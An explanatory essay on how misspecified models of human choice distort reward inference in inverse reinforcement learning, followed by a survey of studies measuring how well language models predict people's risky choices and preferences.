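With unlimited data, a wrong β is harmless here because it only multiplies the inferred reward by a constant. Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β does harm when the data contain only a few choices.

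The Boltzmann model can still identify what a person prefers when its probabilities are badly wrong, as long as the person chooses the best option more often than any other. The diner who prefers the café but gives in to temptation two days out of three doesn't meet this condition, and neither do the many people who give the wrong answer to the problem about Linda the bank teller.

### A wrong discount factor

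None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor, because some combinations of rewards cancel out at one discount factor but not at another.

Suppose borrowing money gives someone a reward of 900 today, and repaying it tomorrow gives her a reward of −1,000. To borrow it, she has to walk down a noisy street, which has a reward of −1. Her discount factor is 0.89 per day, so the loan is worth 900 − 890 − 1 = 9 to her, and she takes it. An algorithm is given her rewards for borrowing and repaying, but it assumes a discount factor of 0.9, so it calculates that the two cancel exactly. To explain her choice, it infers that she enjoys walking down the noisy street, with a reward of 9.

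If the machine also plans with a factor of 0.9, it will still take out the same loan for her, because the two mistakes cancel. But if it uses the inferred reward in another situation, it might send her down the noisy street when there is no loan to collect.

A nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct inferred reward, although Skalse and Abate at first expected that it would. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, if they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, if they rank them in opposite orders. Nearly all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart. However small the error in the discount factor, the true and inferred rewards can be at least about 0.5 apart. The same is true of small errors about where a person's actions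 lead.

They also prove that small errors in predicted behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward under any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward. For example, according to the Boltzmann model, someone who chooses tea over coffee 50.1% of the time prefers tea, and someone who chooses it 49.9% of the time prefers coffee. An algorithm that is wrong by 0.2 percentage points could therefore infer the wrong preference. This mistake hardly matters if the person values the drinks almost equally, but a person with a very low β may choose almost at random even between drinks they value very differently.

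A more accurate model may not solve the problem for people who discount hyperbolically. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that these people's behaviour generally doesn't contain enough information to identify the best policy for them.

### Why the two sets of results differ

Hong and colleagues also considered wrong discount factors and reached a more reassuring conclusion. They prove that the divergence can't exceed a fixed multiple of the error in the factor:

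$$D\;\le\;\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\;|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*|$$

Here |*A*| is the number of available actions, *R*max is the largest possible reward, γ* is the person's discount factor, and γ̃ is the assumed one. If strong log-concavity also holds, the error in the reward shrinks to zero as the assumed factor approaches the true one.

This limit is very loose for realistic values. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.91, the limit is 8.9. A model that gave all four actions equal probability would have a divergence of only 1.39 for a person who always took the same one.

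The two sets of results are compatible because they use different measures of error in the reward. Hong and colleagues measure the distance between the numbers that define the reward functions. Skalse and Abate object that 0.01 and −0.01 are close but express opposite preferences, while 1 and 100 are far apart but can express the same preference.

Both results apply to the noisy street. Suppose all the rewards are a thousand times smaller. The street is then worth −0.001 to the borrower, and the algorithm infers a value of 0.009. The error is 0.01, which is tiny by Hong and colleagues' measure, and it would shrink if the assumed discount factor were closer to 0.89. But the algorithm still infers the wrong sign for her preference. Whether that matters depends on how much 0.001 means to her, and her choices alone don't reveal the scale of her rewards.

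The results also cover different sets of possible reward functions. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the reward function had one unknown number, such as the position of a landing pad. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function, and a model fails their test if there is a single bad case. They acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards could remove the bad cases, although the designer would have to be sure that the restriction didn't exclude the true reward.

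Such a restriction may be easy to justify for a simple task. Changing the delivery robot's discount factor from 0.9 to 0.89 lowers the value of driving on to the customer only from 12.15 to 11.88, so inferring rewards from its behaviour with the wrong factor would cause only a small error. The danger is greater when large losses and gains nearly cancel, as they may when someone studies for a degree or saves for retirement. People are also more likely to want an assistant's help with these decisions than with choosing where to leave a parcel.

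### What to measure

An experiment could show which results apply to a given task. The experimenter would pay people to play a game such as the delivery game, so that she knew the true reward, and would vary how much each action earned. Some versions should include a large loss followed by a slightly larger gain, because Skalse and Abate's results predict trouble there.

She would first check how often people took the highest-reward action. If they took it more often than any other in every situation, the Boltzmann model could identify the best behaviour even if its probabilities were inaccurate. The evidence is mixed. When one gamble was clearly better, most responses in the choices13k dataset favoured it, but most people get the Linda problem wrong. These results also describe groups, whereas the condition has to hold for each person whose reward the algorithm infers.

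She would then check whether people became steadily more or less likely to take each action as its reward rose. If they became less likely to take an action when its reward was higher, as with the suspicious shopper, Hong and colleagues' guarantee would not apply. If their choices were nearly certain across most reward levels, the guarantee might apply but be too loose to help.

The most direct test would use the choices of half the participants to build a series of increasingly accurate models. An algorithm would use each model to infer the pay from the other half's choices, and a machine would act on the inferred pay in a new version of the game. If the machine earned more with each improvement in the model, designers would have good reason to keep improving models for that task. If a model that predicted people better made the machine earn less, designers could no longer judge a model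 by how well it predicts.

This experiment would not get around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because the experimenter pays participants and so knows what they want. People may also pursue a payment more carefully than their own goals. To study those goals, she would have to ask participants which of their choices they stood by after reflection, and assume that their answers were better evidence of their values than the choices themselves.

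## How well language models predict people's choices

A language model contains an implicit model of how people choose, which no designer wrote down. It learns this implicit model by predicting text, much of which describes people making decisions. A chatbot uses it to answer questions such as whether a friend would take a pay cut to work nearer home. Researchers study the implicit model by asking a language model about many choices and comparing its answers with what people did.

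A language model's predictions about people can differ from the choices it makes itself, just as an accountant who files her taxes on time can predict that a client will file late. Many experiments test only the model's own choices, which are weak evidence of how well it predicts other people's.

### Predictions that follow expected value

*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested language models' predictions on 9,831 problems from the choices13k dataset. Given a description of two gambles, the model predicted which one a person would choose, either immediately or after reasoning step by step. The table shows how closely the step-by-step predictions correlated with which gamble had the higher expected value, and with the share of people who chose each gamble.

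| Model | Correlation with higher expected value | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |

People's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with the higher expected value, while GPT-4o's predictions of those choices had a correlation above 0.9. GPT-4o therefore predicted that people would follow expected value much more closely than they did. When the researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to make the choices themselves, the correlations with expected value were also above 0.9, so both models chose much as they predicted people would.

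When the models answered immediately, their answers were less like those of an expected-value maximiser but not much more like people's. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of choice to GPT-4 Turbo's immediate answers. The best fit was a mixture in which the model sometimes weighted probabilities correctly and sometimes ignored them. A model that ignored them would treat a 1% chance of $100 as an even chance, worth $50, and predict that people prefer it to a certain $40. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers were less rational and closer to people's actual choices.

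### How much of the gap is irrationality

Liu and colleagues call expected value the rational model, but by that standard ordinary caution counts as irrational. Someone with $50 and Bernoulli's logarithmic utility values an even chance of $100 or nothing at $36.60, so she takes a certain $40 instead. She obeys all four axioms and still lowers the correlation. (The bonuses in choices13k were too small for caution about total wealth to explain much, but a utility function fitted to the payoffs still predicted the majority's choice in most problems, as Peterson and colleagues found.)

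Random error also lowers the correlation. Suppose people care only about expected value, but 90% pick the better gamble when it is much better and 55% when it is slightly better. If the two kinds of problem are equally common, the share of people choosing a gamble has a correlation of 0.79, not 1, with whether that gamble has the higher expected value. The correlation of 0.48 therefore reflects caution, noise and the departures that prospect theory describes.

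The wording of the question also pushed the models towards expected value. According to the prompt, the person chooses "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received" and gets a tenth of the result as a bonus, or nothing if the result is negative, so losses cost her nothing. An even chance of winning $30 or losing $20 has an expected value of $5 and an expected bonus of $1.50, while a certain $10 gives a bonus of $1. Someone who wanted the largest expected bonus would take the gamble, and the benchmark would count her choice as a mistake.

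GPT-4o's predictions also captured something about people's choices that expected value leaves out. They seldom departed from expected value, but those departures tended to be right. If the departures had been unrelated to people's choices, the predictions would have had a correlation of about 0.46 with those choices (0.944 × 0.484), but the actual correlation was 0.61.

Step-by-step reasoning also increased the squared error of GPT-4 Turbo's predictions from 0.137 to 0.160, although it slightly raised their correlation with people's choices, from 0.60 to 0.64. When reasoning step by step, the model gave the same answer to a problem every time, so the researchers recorded a prediction that either everybody or nobody would choose a gamble. If 70% of people choose a gamble, a prediction of 100% has a squared error of 0.09, while a prediction of 50% has a squared error of 0.04. Asking the model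 for percentages instead somewhat weakened the link between its answers and expected value, but the answers were no closer to people's choices.

### Predictions that were too cautious

A later study found that GPT-4o and o1-mini, a small reasoning model, made the opposite error and predicted more cautious choices than people made. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, gave the models the age, gender, education, income and city of survey respondents in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing, and had them answer lottery questions as each respondent would. o1-mini's answers were closer to the respondents' than GPT-4o's were. For the respondents in Hong Kong and Nanjing, the predictions were less accurate in Chinese than in English.

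These errors moved the models' answers away from the option with the higher expected value. In eight of the nine Sydney questions, that was the riskier option. One question offered a choice between a certain 8 and an even chance of 20 or 0.5, which averages 10.25.

The instructions probably explain much of the difference between the two studies' results. Liu and colleagues told the model that the person wanted as many dollars as possible. Song and colleagues told it that the survey measured attitudes to risk, and asked it to compare "the expected income with the potential risks". The gambles and the personal details also differed, so nobody has isolated the effect of the wording. Whatever the cause, a developer can't assume that a model's predictions will always err towards expected value.

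### Inferring what people like

Liu and colleagues also tested reward inference. They adapted an experiment in which people saw 47 choices between bags of sweets and ranked the choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked one particular sweet. Someone who takes that sweet alone over a bag of two other sweets probably likes it a lot. In another version, electric shocks replaced the sweets. Taking one shock instead of two reveals very little about the chooser's preferences.

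People's rankings of the sweets had a correlation of 0.98 with those of a Bayesian observer that assumes choosers are noisily rational. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's rankings had a correlation with people's of 0.97 for sweets and 0.87 for shocks. Without step-by-step reasoning, the correlation for sweets was 0.65.

GPT-4o was poor at predicting people's choices but very good at inferring what people infer from a choice. Liu and colleagues explain this by saying that people also expect others to be more rational than they are. They cite a 2006 study by David Faro and Yuval Rottenstreich, in which people predicted that others would be closer to risk-neutral than they were. A model trained on what people write may have learned to predict choices in the same way. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because Liu and colleagues did not compare the models' predictions with people's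 predictions about the same gambles.

An assistant that interprets people's choices as a friend would is easy to talk to, but it may also repeat the friend's mistakes. For example, both could wrongly conclude that the donut-shop diner prefers donuts. The task with sweets can't show whether they would make this mistake, because nothing in it suggests temptation or haste.

### Newer models choosing for themselves

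The models in Liu and colleagues' study date from 2024, before most developers released models trained to reason at length. Several newer studies tested such models on gambles, but they mostly measured the models' own choices. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave the same choices to 20 language models and 360 people in the United States. The models fell into two groups:

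- The leading reasoning models, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed expected value closely, with correlations from 0.86 to 1.
- The leading conversational models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had correlations below 0.5.

People's choices had a correlation of only 0.14 with expected value, partly because the study used just three basic pairs of gambles, which highlighted how people depart from expected value.

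The conversational models also imitated people poorly. The highest correlation between any leading model and the human participants was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5. Conversational models often changed their answer when the researchers swapped the order of the gambles or described gains as losses. People, like the reasoning models, did this much less. A model's departures from expected value can therefore differ from people's.

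Training in mathematics seems to account for much of the split. When Ge and colleagues compared open models that share a starting point, the versions trained for mathematical reasoning followed expected value more closely. But models usually came closer to expected value when they had to give a one-sentence reason than when they had to give a mathematical explanation or none.

In some trials, the researchers replaced the stated probabilities with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. This made the choices of all the leading models more like people's and less like those of an expected-value maximiser, with the conversational models changing most. The human participants' choices moved towards expected value instead.

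*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) found a similar pattern in more recent models, with stakes of up to £12. GPT-5.2, GPT-5 nano, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5 took a gamble at least 94% of the time when it had the higher expected value, and at most 10% when it had the lower. Others were less consistent. GPT-4o mini, for example, took the gamble 54% of the time when it had the lower expected value.

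The nine models whose choices Marks and Vollberg analysed showed little loss aversion. Their estimated weight on losses relative to gains ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with Tversky and Kahneman's 2.25 for people. If value is proportional to money, an even chance of winning £12 or losing £10 is worth taking at a weight of 1.04, GPT-5 nano's highest estimate. At 2.25, the prize would have to exceed £22.50.

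However, when asked how a single win or loss would feel, eight of the nine models gave gains more weight than equal losses, the reverse of loss aversion. When two of the models rated many outcomes together, their ratings became almost proportional to the amounts of money. The buyers in Hsee's music dictionary study also changed their valuations when they could compare dictionaries. The models' ratings seldom helped to explain their choices, so developers can't rely on a chatbot's account of how a loss would feel to predict which bets it will take.

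### Steady bets and cautious people

A model that follows expected value can look more competent than a person who is only more careful. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with 360 people on three psychological tests, with 120 people per test. In one test, a coin was hidden in one of ten red or blue boxes, and players bet a share of their points on the colour of that box. People typically bet about a quarter of their points when six boxes were one colour and four the other, and they bet more as the odds improved. Two reasoning models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, bet about 90% whatever the odds and earned the highest scores.

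The people's strategy has a good justification, though. If a correct bet wins as much as a wrong one loses, someone with logarithmic utility and no other points should bet 20% when the split is six to four and 80% when it is nine to one. That is roughly how people behaved. The models' strategy earns more on average, but at six to four it has a 40% chance of losing nearly everything. Li and colleagues caution against substituting such models for human judgement, and this test gives a reason. A model that bet a client's savings this way would ignore a kind of risk aversion that expected utility theory allows.

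### Answers that only look human

In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models how much they would pay to play the St Petersburg lottery. Prizes in their version start at $2 instead of $1, but the expected value is still infinite. At the usual setting for varied answers, 26 of the models named a finite price, and the median was $10. People also offer small sums, so the models' answers resembled human ones.

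The resemblance disappeared when the researchers limited the game to 20 tosses, which gave it an expected value of $21. Someone paying for a slim chance of a fortune should now offer less, but 26 of the 28 models changed their offers to the expected value.

Huang and colleagues describe the second answer as computationally rational, but it is inconsistent with the first. The shortened game never pays more than the full one and sometimes pays less, so a model that offers $10 for the full game and $21 for the shortened one is offering more for the worse game. Neither caution nor expected value can justify that. More likely, the models calculate when a calculation gives a finite answer, and otherwise name a sum that sounds reasonable.

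Telling the models to answer as a human decision maker often lowered their bids, but most still responded to changes in the game as they had before. A developer who checked only the original game would have concluded that the models shared people's attitude to risk.

### When the gamble comes as a story

*An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) seems to contradict all this, reporting that prospect theory often describes how language models choose. Payne gave five models, two of them reasoning models, short scenarios about business, careers, sport and international crises. Each scenario offered a safe option, a moderate risk and a large risk. One version of each scenario described the stakes as gains and another as losses.

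The effects were sometimes very large. In one story, a coach has two minutes left in a championship game. The models chose the safe tactic 89% of the time when the score was level, and the riskiest tactic 86% of the time when the team was 15 points behind. In a border dispute, they chose the moderately risky option 33% of the time when the story was framed in terms of gains and 75% when it was framed in terms of losses. But in the story about a career change, the effect was reversed, and the models played safe 87% of the time when facing a loss and 42% when facing a gain.

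The main reason for the disagreement is that all three options in every story had the same expected value. A model that always followed expected value could choose any of them, so other cues determined the choice. Marks and Vollberg found that most models took a sure amount over a gamble with the same expected value. A model can therefore choose by expected value when one option's is higher, and by the story or a habit of caution when the options are equal.

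The coach's choice also makes sense without prospect theory, so the models' answers may simply reflect how the sport works. When the score is level, the safe tactic guarantees a half-point lead, which would win the game, while the riskier tactics have a 50% and a 25% chance of producing any lead. A coach who cares only about winning should play safe. When the team is far behind, half a point is useless, and most coaches would order a desperate attack.

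Payne also removed the stories and presented the options in mathematical notation. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 then called the options equally good in 396 of 400 cases. He concludes that the bias is in the language of the stories. He may be right, but his notation also defined value as proportional to the amount gained. This amounts to an instruction to ignore risk, so the test couldn't have detected risk aversion. When the models had to pick one option, they always picked the certain one.

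Model type explains less here than it did for Ge and colleagues. In the stories, o3 and the reasoning version of Claude were about as easily swayed as the other models. In the military stories, o3 usually worked out the expected values correctly but still took more risk when it faced a loss. Mathematical training evidently helps a model act on numbers that favour one option, but it doesn't determine what the model does when the numbers favour none, which may be common when people ask for career advice.

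### Guessing what other people will guess

Predicting people matters even more when the best choice depends on what they do. In a guessing game called the beauty contest, players choose a number between 0 and 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to some fraction of the average, often two thirds. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) describes the usual explanation of how people play, which is that each player assumes she reasons further than the others. If the others guess at random, the average is about 50 and the best reply is 33. If they all choose 33, the best reply is 22. A player who expects everyone to repeat this reasoning indefinitely chooses 0.

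Choosing 0 is a mistake against ordinary players. If their average guess is 36, the target is two-thirds of that, or 24, so a player who guesses 24 beats a perfectly logical player who guesses 0.

*Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) is the main study of how language models overestimate people's rationality. The models tested included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash (The Daily Star, *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*). They made this mistake with both first-year students and experienced scientists as opponents, and often lost by playing "too smart" (HSE University, *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*).

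A model may guess low because the game is famous and the textbook answer was in its training data, rather than because of what it believes about its opponents. *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners* (2025) uses a two-player version partly to reduce this problem. But with two players and a target of two thirds of the average, the lower number always wins. Zero is therefore a safe choice against any opponent, and choosing it doesn't show what the model expects its opponent to do. A better test would also ask the model to predict the average.

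### Models trained on human choices

A developer who wants accurate predictions can train a language model on people's actual choices. Liu and colleagues mention that Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz did this with choices13k in 2023, and that the resulting model predicted people's choices about as well as networks built for the purpose. The models without this training therefore predicted poorly because of what they had learned, not because language models can't learn to predict people's choices.

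Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) extended the approach to psychology as a whole with a model called Centaur. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of 160 experiments in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. Centaur predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data better than the original Llama did, and in nearly every experiment better than the theories psychologists had designed for that experiment. It also predicted choices well after some changes to the experiments, such as a new cover story.

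Critics dispute Binz and colleagues' description of Centaur as a model of human cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without proposing a mechanism that produces it. The same method would probably fit any data with regular patterns, including data that didn't come from people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that matching people's answers can't show that a system reaches them as people do, since a system with no cognition could give the same answers.

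A model trained on real purchases could predict phone insurance sales well without reasoning as customers do. This difference in reasoning hardly matters to a shop that wants to forecast sales, but it matters more when an assistant changes the situation, for example by explaining the odds. Customers who had misjudged the odds may then drop the insurance, while those who couldn't afford a new phone will keep it, and past purchases may not show which customers are which.

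Centaur also does not solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. Even if its predictions of behaviour were perfect, an assistant could not tell from them which of a person's choices to help with and which to question.

### Training a predictor and an adviser

Liu and colleagues suggest training one model to match how people behave and another to match what people expect of a system that helps them. The first should keep human shortcuts, such as accepting a slightly worse option to save effort, and the second should avoid them.

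An adviser still needs good predictions. Suppose a client can save by making a payment herself each month or by setting up an automatic transfer. Paying by hand gives her $1,050 at the end of the year if she never misses a payment, but only $300 if she gives up. The automatic transfer gives her $1,000 for certain. An adviser that expects her to carry out her plans will recommend paying by hand. But if people like her keep it up only 60% of the time, paying by hand yields $750 on average, $250 less than the transfer. It has the higher average only if her chance of keeping it up is above 93%.

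A model trained to imitate people would make the opposite mistake if it gave the advice itself. It might correctly predict that clients like her choose to pay by hand, and then recommend that. The adviser should use the prediction as a fact about the client but choose its recommendation by a different standard, including the attitude to risk it ought to take on her behalf.

A single model might be able to both predict people's choices and give good advice if users specified in the prompt which they wanted. The evidence so far is discouraging, because telling models to answer as humans changed their bids in the St Petersburg game but not most of their responses to changes in the rules. Training two versions of the same starting model, one on recorded choices and the other on judgements of good advice, would be more reliable, though Liu and colleagues have proposed this but not tested it.

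The two versions would also need different tests. Raters can judge whether advice is clear and useful, but they are poor judges of predictions about other people because they tend to overestimate how rational others are. They may therefore approve a prediction that makes the same mistake. A developer should instead test the predictions against choices people have already made, using gambles and stories the model did not see in training.
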